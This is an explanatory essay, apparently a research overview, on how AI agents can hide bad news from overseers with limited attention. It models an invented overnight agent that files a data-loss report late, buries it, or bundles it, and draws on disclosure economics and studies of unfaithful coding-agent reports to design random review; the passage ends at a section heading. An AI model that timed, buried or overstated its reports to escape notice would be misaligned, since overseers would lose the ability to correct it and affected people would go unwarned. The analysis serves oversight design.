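# Timing and prominence of bad news in AI agents' reports to overseers with limited attention

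## How a true report can hide bad news

AI agents are programs, built on language models, that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent may edit files, run commands and query a database for hours, then write a report of what it did. The people responsible for the work judge it largely by that report. Much of the research on these reports concerns their accuracy, but an agent can state every fact correctly and still leave its reader unaware of a serious failure if it mentions the failure when nobody is reading or where nobody looks. Governments and litigants have long used timing and placement in this way, and economists have studied the practice in companies' earnings announcements.

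### An agent on the night shift

In an invented example, a team of four runs a booking website for dental clinics. They write software by day, and an agent updates libraries, fixes small bugs and tidies the database when they are off. It works from six in the evening until eight in the morning, and all weekend. It files a report on each finished job, about ten on a weeknight and forty between Friday evening and Monday morning.

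One member of the team is the overseer, meaning whoever reads the agent's reports and can step in. (Elsewhere the overseer might be a second AI system acting for a person.) This overseer has twenty minutes a day for the reports and needs two minutes for each, so they read 100% of the reports that arrive on a Tuesday morning but only 25% of those waiting on a Monday. The share of reports the overseer reads is called the reading rate. Monday's rate is low because of limited attention, the general condition in which an overseer receives more than one person can read and weigh.

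At 2:10 one Saturday morning, a script that the agent wrote to remove duplicate bookings deletes 214 genuine ones. The agent restores 180 from a backup. The other 34 are lost, so those patients will turn up at clinics that don't expect them. The loss is an adverse item, meaning a fact that the overseer would want to know and that reflects badly on the agent or its work. It is also urgent, because the clinics could still search their own diaries and phone the patients if they heard in time.

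There are now two records of the accident: a log, which the surrounding software makes automatically as the agent acts, and a report, which the agent writes about its work for the overseer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) bases its whole method on this difference. Because the agent does not write the log, a researcher can check the report against it.

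In practice, the log is too long for the overseer to do the same, and nothing in it marks what matters. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 5,851 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents and counted a median of 59 logged actions per session, against a median of four claims in the closing report. If each of the forty weekend jobs were that long, the overseer would face some 2,400 logged actions on Monday, with the deletion listed in the same format as the rest. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which sets out a standard form for such logs, calls for as complete a record of the session as the software can make, but notes that the log by itself does not establish how the work turned out. Someone would still have to subtract 180 from 214 to find that 34 people have no appointment.

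Developers who oversee coding agents normally hand over a task, return to a report, and use it to decide what to accept and what to look into, according to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026).

### Four ways for the item to go missing

Two lines would have been enough for the overseer to act on. The table gives that plain version first, then four versions that fail.

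| Version | Line one | Line two |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | My script deleted 214 genuine bookings; I restored 180, and 34 are gone. | I removed the duplicates, and all tests pass. |
| False statement | I removed the duplicate bookings, and all tests pass. | I lost no genuine bookings. |
| Omission | I removed the duplicate bookings, and all tests pass. | The bookings page now loads twice as fast. |
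| Delay | *Saturday, 02:40:* I removed the duplicate bookings, and all tests pass. | *The next Friday, 18:30:* Last Saturday's script also deleted 34 genuine bookings for good. |
| Low prominence | I removed the duplicate bookings, all tests pass, and the bookings page loads twice as fast. | Other notes: updated two libraries, compressed old log files, could not recover 34 genuine bookings, corrected the page footer. |

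Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports by coding agents against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Omissions can matter just as much. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The agent noticed that, under certain configurations, a user who changed a password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error instead of being logged out normally. A reader could learn of this risk from the full record but not from the agent's progress reports.

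A true report can hide bad news through delay or low prominence. Reporting delay is the time between an event in the log and its first mention to the overseer, in this case more than six days. Prominence, or salience, is how easily a reader notices an item, given its position, format, wording and surroundings. Both failing versions, the delayed one and the buried one, state the fact about the 34 bookings correctly, so both pass an ordinary accuracy check. For example, the automatic detector that Yang and colleagues built compares each claim in a report with the session's records, and every claim in both versions would pass.

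The four are less distinct than they look in a table. The delayed report is an omission until Friday evening, and an auditor who examined it on Wednesday could not tell that a correction was coming. Low prominence gets closer to omission as the wording gets vaguer. If the agent had written "restored 180 of 214 bookings" among its notes, a reader would have had to subtract to find the loss. Much of what goes missing from real reports falls between low prominence and omission. Xu and colleagues had two people classify a sample of facts that a reader of the full record could recover and a reader of the reports could not. By their weighted estimates, 55% to 59% of the gap came from facts that the agent had mentioned without enough detail, and 34% to 42% from facts it had not mentioned at all.

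Giving bad news low prominence can also lead an agent to say something false. An agent that puts the lost bookings in a list of notes needs something else for its opening line, and a cheerful statement about the whole job is the natural choice. It could truthfully write "I removed the duplicate bookings", but "The clean-up went without problems" would be false even if the notes mentioned the loss. Yang and colleagues found that overstated success was the most common fault in claims that agents retracted after users challenged them. It accounted for 69% of 339 such claims and sometimes appeared alongside genuine edits and tests that had passed.

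### Bundling, and where people have seen it before

The overnight agent could also hold the news of the lost bookings until Sunday night and send it with thirty other reports. Bundling means sending bad news together with much other material. It usually delays the news, because the agent waits for other reports to accumulate, and it makes the news less prominent, because the other material surrounds it. Bundling works because the overseer has a fixed twenty minutes, and each extra report takes up some of that time, even if its contents are harmless.

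In Britain, releasing awkward news when few people will notice it is called "take out the trash day", after an episode of the television drama *The West Wing* in which the White House releases such stories late on a Friday because Saturday's newspapers have the fewest readers. The British version tends to fall just before Parliament's summer holiday. Joe Marshall of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted 30 written ministerial statements on the Monday before the 2019 recess, against an average of 5.3 per sitting day (*'Taking out the trash day' is alive and well*). The annual report on Crossrail, a London railway that was late and over budget, came out in the same rush. In 2023, ministers made 13 written statements on the day the House of Commons broke up for the summer, and 753 documents appeared or changed on the government's website (Institute for Government, *Why government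 (still) needs to dispose of 'Take Out the Trash Day'*). They included the severance costs for political advisers under two short-lived prime ministers, £1.9 million and £1 million. The Commons could not respond to any of it until September.

British governments schedule announcements on the "grid", a central calendar introduced by Tony Blair's communications chief, Alastair Campbell, according to the Institute for Government's *The dangers of No.10's attempt to take back control of government communications*. The grid is ordinarily used to give each good announcement its own day, but it also shows which days are already full, so it can help a government choose a quiet or crowded day for bad news.

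The best-documented case involved only timing. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, less than an hour after the second aircraft struck the World Trade Center, the British ministerial adviser Jo Moore emailed Alun Evans, her department's director of communications. She wrote that it was now "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury", and suggested councillors' expenses. Evans (2021) explains in *'A good day to bury bad news'* that the department was legally bound to announce the change in councillors' payments, so Moore could not suppress it. She proposed to choose when to announce it, not to misstate it. Clement (2001) reported in *Infamous memo on expenses baffles specialists* that the press release went out the next day, less than an hour before the weekly deadline of the trade magazine most likely to ask questions about it.

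Lawyers call bundling a document dump. In an American civil lawsuit, each side must hand over documents that the other requests, and a party with a damaging memorandum can comply by delivering it inside a mass of irrelevant paper. The official notes to Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure quote a bar association committee's 1977 finding that it was apparently not rare for parties to do this deliberately "in the hope of obscuring significance". Since 1980 the rule has required a party either to produce documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business or to organise and label them to match the request. Because this requirement covers only how the documents are arranged, a judge can enforce it without deciding whether the party meant to hide anything.

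### Strategic reporting and thin reporting

Motive is hard to establish from the outside, as the political cases show. Moore's press release was unremarkable, and the news editor of the trade magazine could find only one sensitive point in it, about councillors' pensions. Her email revealed her motive when it reached the newspapers a few weeks later. Tony Wright, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the affair, told MPs that she should have left government the moment she sent it, according to Hansard (2003), the official record of debates. Most crowded release days leave no such email behind. The Institute for Government concedes that ministers and officials may simply be rushing to finish things before a deadline. Marshall adds that the government does not control the timing of every report and that many of the announcements are routine or even welcome.

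An agent's report raises the same doubt, because an agent could write exactly the same text for different reasons. Suppose that on Wednesday the overseer finds the line about the 34 bookings between the compressed log files and the page footer. Perhaps the agent put it there because few people read that far. That would be strategic reporting, which means choosing timing or prominence because of its effect on what the overseer notices. Or perhaps the agent lists everything after its main result in the order in which it happened, and keeps each entry short because its instructions call for brevity. Leaving much out for reasons like these is thin reporting.

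There is good evidence that thin reporting is widespread. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that closing reports referred to only 9.4% of the actions in the log. The share of actions left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. If agents were mostly trimming their reports to hide trouble, one would expect a wider difference. But the measure covers all actions, and most are trivial, such as file reads and searches. An agent could mention its one important deletion where a reader would probably miss it, and the average would barely change. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that their data do not show intent.

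The two differ in how the agent would have behaved with a different reader. With thin reporting, the overnight agent would not have moved the lost bookings to the top, or reported them on Saturday instead of Friday, if it had expected the overseer to read every line immediately, because the reader's habits played no part in the result.

Thin reporting and strategic reporting need different remedies. Better instructions improve thin reporting. A template that begins with "data lost or damaged" would put the 34 bookings on the first line, because the agent has no reason to hide them. Direct questions also help. Xu and colleagues found that agents correctly answered 93.6% of questions about the state of their own work, though an overseer has to suspect something before asking. An agent that reports strategically could complete the same template truthfully but send it on Friday evening, or list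 twenty trivial items under the heading alongside the serious one. If the overseer adds more rules about form, the agent can look for choices the rules still leave open. The overseer would have to remove those choices, remove the incentive to conceal, or compare reports with the log instead of relying on the agent's selection.

### What an agent would need

To report strategically, an agent needs a reason to prefer that bad news go unnoticed, a belief about when or what the overseer reads, and control over the report's timing and layout. "Reason" and "belief" can mean only that the agent's choices depend on what happens after the overseer notices the news and on information about the overseer's habits. The agent need not feel embarrassed or have a secret plan.

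An agent's reason to play down bad news could come from its instructions, such as a target for jobs closed without complaint, or from its training. Yang and colleagues note that an evaluator who credits claims of success without examining the records rewards the report rather than the work, and that training on such judgements may reinforce those claims. An overseer who gives good marks to every report that raises no alarm creates much the same incentive.

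The overnight agent can easily learn its overseer's reading habits. It may have access to the team's shared calendar, and it receives the overseer's replies. Over a few months, those replies would show that the overseer asks about weeknight jobs but almost never about anything filed on a Saturday. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that an agent able to predict what goes uninspected could choose its timing accordingly. The agent might also have a general belief about when people pay less attention, since the human writing used to train models includes many remarks about Friday afternoons. Acting on a mistaken belief is still strategic reporting, as when an agent reports bad news on a Sunday to hide it but this overseer happens to catch up on reading that day.

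An agent's freedom to choose the timing and layout of its reports depends on the software around it. If that software sends each report as soon as a job ends, the agent cannot hold back news of the lost bookings until Friday evening, and a late report must have another cause, such as a fault in the mail system or the agent's failure to notice the loss. If the software also fixes the order of the fields, the agent controls little beyond the wording inside each one. The law on councillors' expenses settled whether the department would make its announcement but left the day open, and Moore needed only to choose the day. The overnight agent, as the team has set it up, decides both when to file and what to put first.

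## Calculating when timing and placement hide a bad result

An agent that can choose when to report and what to put first benefits from this only if the overseer fails to correct for it. In the early 1980s, economists modeled a sender who has information and a reader who must act on it. They found that hiding bad news is pointless when the reader fully corrects for the sender's choices.

### Why silence should give the sender away

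*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller may not lie but may be vague or say nothing. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers will take a blank label to mean an empty box, so a seller with even one apple does better by stating the number.

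This argument, known as unravelling, also applies to the overnight agent. Suppose jobs lose from 0 to 100 bookings, with every number equally likely, and no agent reports its losses. The overseer then assumes the average, 50. An agent that lost only 10 would look better if it reported them, and so would every agent that lost fewer than 50. Once those agents report, the overseer takes silence to mean a loss between 50 and 100, with an average of 75, so an agent that lost 60 now gains by reporting too. This continues until every agent has a reason to report except one that lost 100. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who may conceal any piece of data but may not misreport it. If the buyer can detect concealment, the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant to the purchase.

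The result depends on several assumptions:

- The sender tells the truth, because readers can check any statement afterwards at no cost.
- Disclosure costs the sender nothing.
- The reader knows that the sender has the information.
- The reader knows what the sender wants them to believe.
- The reader takes in whatever the sender discloses, notices what is missing and works out why.

Limited attention violates the last assumption, and some of the others are also doubtful for AI agents. Every extra line counts against an agent told to be brief, and an agent may not have noticed the damage it did. Either is an innocent reason for silence, so an agent's silence is weaker evidence that it is hiding a bad result.

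Milgrom also examined a buyer who can absorb only *k* of the salesman's *N* pieces of data. In the equilibrium he describes (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone), the salesman shows the *k* most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown. This buyer is a sceptical reader, one who draws conclusions from when, how or whether a sender reported something.

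Such scepticism would keep the overseer from thinking too well of the agent, but it would do much less for the patients in the booking example. *k* can be small, as in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's median of four claims for 59 logged actions. If all four claims are favourable, a sceptical overseer can lower their opinion of the job, but they still don't know that 34 people have lost their appointments, or which clinics to phone.

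### How much silence an inattentive reader allows

Sales of salad dressing in the United States offer some evidence that real readers are less sceptical than Grossman's buyers. Mostly low-fat brands stated their fat content on labels before federal rules made this compulsory in 1994. The fattier dressings lost market share once they had to state it too, although attentive buyers should already have assumed the worst when a label left it out. *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention* (Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, 2004) cites this case and models how such silence can persist.

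They separate two kinds of attention. A share *a* of readers notice an item if the sender discloses it. A share *w* notice if the sender withholds it, and draw the right conclusion. Everyone else keeps their prior, meaning what they believed beforehand. The sender wants the highest possible average opinion and discloses any result above a threshold *T*:

*T* = *g* × (average of all results) + (1 − *g*) × (average of results below *T*), where *g* = (*a* − *w*) / *a*

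Suppose an agent's jobs score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The average of all results is 50 and the average below the threshold *T* is *T*/2, so the equation reduces to *T* = 100*g* / (1 + *g*). If 80% of readers notice disclosures but only 20% notice silence, *g* is 0.75 and the agent withholds every score below about 43. If the share who notice silence rises to 60%, the threshold falls to 20, and at 80% it falls to zero and the agent discloses everything, as in the apple example.

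Disclosure therefore depends on readers' attention to silence relative to their attention to disclosures. If readers notice only 10% of each, the agent still discloses everything, though most readers miss it. Reading disclosures more carefully can make an agent less forthcoming. If attention to silence stays at 20% while attention to disclosures rises from 40% to 80%, the threshold below which the agent stays silent rises from 33 to 43. An agent with a mediocre result now expects more readers to see it if it reports, but no more to notice if it stays silent. An overseer who reads every report but never asks which jobs produced none gives agents this incentive to withhold mediocre results.

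The same model covers delay. An agent that withholds an item on Tuesday and releases it on Friday has to consider how much attention the item will get on Friday. If few people read on Fridays, waiting until then has much the same effect as withholding the item without many people noticing. Hirshleifer and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why companies might save bad earnings for a Friday.

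### What missed readings do to average beliefs

For an item that the sender does disclose, the effect of inattention is simple to calculate. If a share *f* of readers miss the item and keep their prior, then

average belief = (1 − *f*) × truth + *f* × prior

Suppose the overseer expects a clean-up job to lose two bookings, and this one lost 34. On a Tuesday, when the overseer reads every report, *f* is 0 and the average belief is 34. On a Monday, when the overseer reads 25% of reports, *f* is 0.75 and the average belief is 0.25 × 34 + 0.75 × 2 = 10. By filing on Monday, the agent lowers the average belief by 24 bookings without misstating anything.

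The error equals *f* × (prior − truth), where *f* is the share of readers who miss the news. It grows with the gap between the news and what the reader expected, so an agent has most to gain by hiding its worst results. The error is negative for good news, so an agent would want to release good news when *f* is low. Prominence affects *f* just as timing does, because more readers miss a line placed between the compressed log files and the page footer.

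*Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2002) models company accounts with a fraction *f* of investors who are inattentive. The share price is a weighted average of the attentive and inattentive groups' beliefs. The weight on the inattentive group equals *f* only if both groups think the investment equally risky, because investors who feel more certain trade more. An overseer's opinion of a job doesn't depend on trading, so a weight of *f* fits it better than it fits a market.

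With a single overseer, though, there is a 75% chance that they think two bookings are gone and a 25% chance that they know 34 are, so they never hold the average belief. If the decision is whether to phone the clinics, the agent's gain is the 75% chance that nobody phones.

The formula also assumes that readers who miss an item don't adjust for having missed it. An overseer who knew that Monday's unread reports tended to contain the bad news would expect more than two lost bookings in each. Hirshleifer and Teoh defend the assumption by arguing that a person too busy to notice something is usually too busy to correct for not noticing it, and that overconfident people see no need to. This is plausible for a habit the overseer has never examined, but much less so after the overseer has found several unpleasant surprises in Monday's unread reports.

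### When ignoring reports is sensible

Duke University's lecture slides *Costly information processing* (2025) point out that Hirshleifer and Teoh assume inattention without explaining it, and that the theory of rational inattention can provide an explanation. The theory goes back to Sims's *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), which models people as acting on the world through a communication channel of limited capacity. Later models often replace the limit with a penalty for using attention. In Bloedel's *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2021), the reader's penalty is proportional to the uncertainty that reading removes.

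The unit of uncertainty is the bit, from Claude Shannon's work on communication. If a report contains an adverse item with probability *p*, the uncertainty about it is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A fair coin toss carries one bit of information. A report with a 10% chance of containing an adverse item carries 0.47 bits, and one with a 2% chance carries 0.14.

Suppose that removing one bit of uncertainty takes the overseer ten minutes and that catching an adverse item saves 50. If 10% of reports contain one, fully checking a report takes 4.7 minutes and saves 5 on average, so it is just worth doing. At 2%, checking takes 1.4 minutes and saves 1, so a sensible overseer skips the report. (The full theory also allows a partial look, such as a skim.) An agent with a long clean record therefore gives its overseer a good reason to stop reading, which makes its next failure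 more likely to go unseen. But if bad news collects on Fridays, *p* rises for Friday's reports, and a rational overseer starts reading them again. The share *f* then depends on what the agent does, whereas the formula above treats it as fixed.

A weakness of this approach is that measuring information in bits leaves out layout. If a two-line report and a ten-page report settle the same yes-or-no question, they remove the same uncertainty, even though the second takes far longer to read. So rational inattention explains why an overseer might skip a whole class of reports better than it explains why they miss the ninth item in a list. For the list, it is more natural to let prominence change *f* directly, as do Hirshleifer and Teoh, who assume that readers absorb prominent information more easily.

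### Leaving things out for the reader's benefit

If attention is scarce, a sender who wants the reader to decide well may also leave things out. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) studied a sender who cares only about the quality of the reader's decision, not the effort of reading. They proved that full information is always best for such a sender if and only if there is one issue to learn about. With several issues, the reader may spend attention on the wrong one, and the sender can redirect it by withholding something.

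Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei's later paper, *Optimal Attention Management* (2022), gives a numerical example. A teacher prepares a student for an exam in which each statement is false (−1), uncertain (0) or true (1). The student may answer with any number from −1 to 1 and loses marks according to the squared distance from the right answer. Learning takes effort, at a rate *c*. The student finds it worthwhile to distinguish two beliefs if the answers they lead to differ by at least √*c* times the distance between the beliefs.

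On the paper's scale, certainty that a statement is true is √2 away from certainty that it is false. The answers differ by 2, so the student will learn to separate them as long as *c* is no more than 2. "True" and "uncertain" are also √2 apart, but their answers differ by only 1, so the student separates them only if *c* is at most ½. Above ½, a student who gets all the material will ignore part of it, and the teacher can do better by choosing which distinctions to blur. At the lower end of the range from ½ to 2, the best plan presents some true or false statements as uncertain. As *c* rises, it becomes better to present uncertain statements as leaning one way.

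An overnight agent could do the same with its job reports. If the overseer won't take the trouble to distinguish "fine", "doubtful" and "failed", an agent working entirely for the overseer's benefit might sort the doubtful jobs into the other two groups. An auditor comparing those reports with the log would find some facts played down and others played up, so selective prominence alone doesn't show bad intent.

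What an agent chooses to include can still be evidence of its aims. Bloedel and Segal (2019) argue in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* that a sender who shares the reader's aims uses simple messages to reduce mistakes, while one with different aims may use detailed messages to exploit inattention. A short report that gives the 34 lost bookings and omits the compressed log files therefore looks helpful, and a long one that includes both looks worse. But a long report could equally come from an agent that can't tell what matters, so any single report is weak evidence of the agent's aims.

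Whether an agent gains from hiding a bad result also depends on what the overseer does when a report goes unread. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) models a reader who sees the sender's message with some probability, which rises with effort, and otherwise keeps their prior belief. The reader knows in advance how informative the messages will be and chooses how much effort to make. Under certain conditions, the sender reveals more when reading takes a little effort than when it takes none, because the reader wouldn't make the effort for an uninformative message. The sender needs the attention of readers who would refuse without further information. If an overseer approves unread work by default, the agent has the opposite incentive, because it gains from being ignored.

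### Whether a second sender helps

Competition between agents may expose what a single agent would hide. In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, Jain and Whitmeyer (2020) model two senders who each decide how much to reveal about their own quality to a reader who must pick one of them. If attending to the information takes enough effort, there is an equilibrium in which the reader learns as much as they would if they controlled what both senders revealed.

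Full disclosure by both senders is an equilibrium when close attention takes the reader a lot of effort. The reader then studies only one sender closely and picks the other unseen if the first looks poor. If the first sender reveals less than the reader wants, the reader can study the other instead and be no worse off. The first sender's chance of being picked stays the same, so it gains nothing by holding back. When attention takes little or no effort, the reader wants to study both senders, and full disclosure by both is no longer an equilibrium.

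These conditions fit few cases of agent supervision. They might fit two agents that attempt the same task separately when the overseer keeps one version, but not two agents that report on one shared failure or a single agent that files forty reports over a weekend. The two agents must also start out about equally promising, and each must decide how informative to be before it learns its own quality. An agent that decides what to say about the lost bookings only after losing them doesn't meet that last condition.

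*Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013) shows that competition among senders to supply information can also leave a reader knowing less, because the reader gets more than they can take in. Hirshleifer and colleagues describe a related effect in which a striking disclosure in one area draws attention away from a disclosure in another. If ten agents report to one overseer, good news from nine could keep the overseer from noticing bad news from the tenth, even if no agent intended it.

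### Why a weak result might arrive late

In the models so far, fewer people read a late report. Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin (2018), in *When to Drop a Bombshell*, give a different reason for delay, which applies even if everyone is paying attention. Their sender privately knows whether it is good or bad and wants to look good at a fixed deadline. Releasing information starts a period of public scrutiny, so an early release leaves more time for flaws to emerge, but it also signals confidence. In equilibrium, bad senders release later than good ones. Gratton and colleagues found support for this in the timing of American presidential scandals and initial public offerings.

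To see the size of the incentive to delay a report, suppose that an overseer decides every Friday whether to keep the week's work, and that each day of checking has a 10% chance of exposing a faulty job. A faulty job has a 34% chance of exposure (1 − 0.9⁴) if it is reported four days before the decision, but only a 10% chance if it is reported one day before. Reporting sound work three days earlier doesn't put it at risk.

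If only faulty jobs were reported late, the overseer could reject every job reported late. In the theory, senders with bad news avoid automatic rejection because only the sender knows when the information became available, and some senders with good news also get it late. This violates another assumption of the unravelling argument, that the reader knows what information the sender has. An overseer of AI agents has an advantage over a voter or an investor because the log records when the job finished. The overseer can therefore distinguish a late report on work that finished late from a late report on work that finished on Monday. The log is less helpful for damage that the agent may not have noticed until Thursday.

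The theory also applies to good news, since an agent with a doubtful success to announce has the same reason to wait. Readers can partly defend themselves by investigating. *Interactive Bayesian Deception under Strategic Timing* (Budkuley and Choudhari, 2026) models a sender who shapes a stream of signals to influence when a reader detects a hidden change, such as the failure of an investment. The reader raises the alarm once the probability of a change passes a threshold, and can pay for extra checks before then. Those checks can lower the sender's maximum gain.

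### A worked example with Tuesdays and Fridays

Suppose an agent files 100 reports, 10 of which contain an adverse item. It files half on Tuesday mornings and half on Friday evenings, and it can choose which reports go in each half. The overseer can read only 55. They read 40 of the 50 Tuesday reports (80%) and 15 of the 50 Friday reports (30%). They can't tell which reports contain bad news before reading them, but they always notice it in the ones they read.

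If the agent splits the ten adverse items at random between Tuesday and Friday, five fall on each day on average, and the overseer reads an average of 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.3 = 5.5 of them. If the agent files all ten on Friday, the overseer reads an average of 10 × 0.3 = 3. In general, with *x* adverse items on Friday, the overseer reads an average of (10 − *x*) × 0.8 + *x* × 0.3 = 8 − 0.5*x*, so each item the agent moves from Tuesday to Friday reduces that average by 0.5.

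How much this helps the agent depends on what the overseer needs to find. With all ten items on Friday, the chance that the overseer finds none of them is under 2%, so the agent is very unlikely to conceal that something is wrong. But any particular item has a 70% chance of going unread, and a patient whose appointment was lost needs the overseer to read the item about that appointment.

The overseer could also notice the pattern, because they would find about three adverse items in the 15 Friday reports they read and none in the 40 Tuesday ones. If the agent had scattered the ten items at random, there would be only about a 0.4% chance that none appeared in those 40 Tuesday reports. The agent could disguise the pattern by leaving two items in Tuesday reports, but the overseer would then read four on average instead of three.

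An overseer who notices that the adverse items arrive on Fridays can read all 50 Friday reports and find all 10 items, but then has only five readings left for Tuesdays. If the agent notices this and moves the adverse items to Tuesdays, each has a 0.1 chance of being read, so the overseer reads an average of 10 × 0.1 = 1. The table shows the average number of adverse items read under four plans that each use 55 readings.

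| Overseer's plan | All 10 on Tuesday | Scattered at random | All 10 on Friday | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read 40 Tuesday, 15 Friday | 8 | 5.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Read 5 Tuesday, 50 Friday | 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Read 50 Tuesday, 5 Friday | 10 | 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Read 55 of the 100, chosen at random | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Under the last plan, every report has a 55% chance of being read, whatever its slot. The overseer therefore reads an average of 5.5 adverse items, no matter where the agent puts them.

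No other plan can guarantee more. Suppose the overseer reads a share *t* of Tuesday's reports and a share *r* of Friday's. The budget requires 50*t* + 50*r* = 55, so *t* + *r* = 1.1, and the smaller share can't exceed 0.55. An agent that knows both shares puts all ten items on the day with the smaller one, so the overseer reads at most 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 of them, and reaches 5.5 only if the shares are equal.

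An overseer might read a few reports from each slot before deciding where to look next. This could work very well against an agent that files everything on Friday, but it can't guarantee finding more than 5.5 items on average. If the agent scatters its ten items at random, every unread report is equally likely to contain one, whatever the overseer has found so far. The overseer then finds an average of 5.5 items in any 55 reports it reads, which is why the third column of the table never changes.

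That column also shows that equal rates don't reduce the overseer's discoveries if the agent was already filing at random. They may be less convenient, since the overseer has to read about 12 more Friday reports and reads 12 fewer Tuesday ones. They also don't prevent delay, because an item filed on Friday still arrives later than it would have on Tuesday.

The calculation treats all adverse items as equally serious. An overseer who cares more about some jobs can read reports on those at a higher rate without making it easier for the agent to hide bad results, provided the agent can't change which jobs count as important. The reading rate must not depend on anything the agent controls, such as the day of filing, which is the reason for using random review as a working rule.

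Reading reports at the same rate every day protects only against the agent's choice of filing day. Suppose the agent also buries its bad news, and the overseer notices only half of the buried items in the reports they read. The 5.5 discoveries then fall to 2.75, and the three under Friday filing fall to 1.5. Choosing reports at random would not recover the missed items, because they are in reports the overseer has already read.

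## How firms and governments time bad news, and what it gains them

In theory, an agent can gain by filing bad news when few people are reading. Company managers and politicians can do the same, and economists have tried to measure how often they do and what they gain. Most of the evidence comes from earnings announcements, the quarterly profit reports of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Managers must meet a deadline, but they choose the day and hour. Researchers can judge how bad the news was by comparing it with analysts' earlier forecasts, and use the share price to measure how strongly investors reacted.

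### The Friday effect

DellaVigna and Pollet (2009), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, studied 143,583 announcements made between January 1995 and June 2006, 8,166 of them on a Friday. They expected the coming weekend to distract investors. To measure the surprise in each announcement, they subtracted the analysts' median forecast from the reported earnings per share and divided by the share price. They then sorted the surprises into eleven groups, from worst to best, and compared how much share prices moved in the best and worst groups.

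If every investor reads the news at once, the gap in returns between shares with good news and shares with bad news opens fully within a day or so. If some investors miss the news, part of the gap opens later, as they catch up. For announcements made from Monday to Thursday, shares in the two groups with the best news outperformed those in the two groups with the worst by 5.8 percentage points by the close of the next trading day. For Friday announcements, this initial gap was about 15% smaller, but it widened about 70% more between the second and the 75th trading day. This later movement made up about 60% of the total reaction to Friday announcements, compared with 40% on other days. Trading volume was also 8% lower around Friday announcements.

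In DellaVigna and Pollet's model, the 60% and 40% are lower limits on the share of investors who were distracted, so *f* in the formula for average beliefs would be at least 0.6 on a Friday and 0.4 on any other weekday. Most of the extra late movement appeared only after about 30 trading days, or six weeks. DellaVigna and Pollet suggest that investors may not realise they have ignored an announcement until something such as later news about the company sends them back to it.

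But investors had caught up by the 75th day, when the total reaction to Friday news was at least as large as the reaction to other news. A company that released a bad result on a Friday therefore gained time, but not a permanently higher share price. In the model, a manager who cares about today's price saves sufficiently bad news for Friday, while one who cares only about the long-term price has no reason to prefer either day.

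The headline figures make the evidence on bad news look stronger than it is. Good surprises raised prices less on Fridays than on other days, and this accounts for most of the muted first reaction. The estimates for bad surprises are less precise.

The 2009 article focuses on investors and cites earlier studies for the claim that managers release worse news on Fridays. An earlier version, DellaVigna and Pollet's *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements* (2005), measured this directly using announcements up to June 2004. Friday announcements were 45% more likely to fall short of analysts' forecasts, and share returns around them were half a percentage point lower.

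### Who was reading

A weak price reaction is indirect evidence of inattention. deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015), in *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, looked for more direct signs that people were reading. For 120,165 announcements between 2000 and 2011, they counted news articles about the results and measured how quickly analysts revised their forecasts. For some of those years, they also had data on downloads of the company's filings from the regulator's website and Google searches for its ticker symbol. They compared each company with itself at other times and controlled for how good or bad the news was.

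| | After hours, against earlier in the day | Busiest days, against quietest | Fridays, against Mondays to Thursdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 7% fewer | 12% fewer | No clear difference |
| Speed of analysts' revisions | 7% slower | 4% slower | No clear difference |
| Downloads of filings | 19% fewer | 30% fewer | More |
| Google searches | No clear difference | 2% fewer | No clear difference |
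| Earnings relative to forecast | Lower by 0.07% of the share price | Lower by 0.10% | Lower by 0.19% |

Managers released worse news after hours, on busy days and on Fridays, and the news was worst on Fridays. On a $50 share, 0.19% is about nine and a half cents of earnings. Attention was lower after hours and on busy days, but not on Fridays. The busy-day result supports Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, who inferred in 2009 that investors pay less attention when many firms report at once. They had found that share prices reacted less at first, and more later, to results announced alongside many others.

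Only 7.6% of announcements fell on a Friday, against 30.5% on a Thursday, so a Friday announcement competed with fewer others for the attention of analysts and journalists, many of whom work at weekends anyway. How much else there is to read matters more than the day of the week. In the booking example, the overseer misses weekend reports because forty of them are waiting on Monday. A single report filed on a quiet Friday evening might be read more closely than any of those forty.

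The managers were in a good position to choose when to report. Companies typically draft their accounts within five days of the quarter's end, and the typical company announces its reporting date about two weeks before reporting, when it probably already knows the result. Moving the date takes almost no effort or money. deHaan and colleagues also found that companies did the opposite with good news, moving it to earlier hours, quieter days and days other than Friday.

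Giving short notice of a reporting date may also reduce the attention bad news gets. In a smaller sample of about 55,000 announcements, companies that gave less notice tended to have worse news, and they received less attention on two of the four measures.

### Investors who read the date

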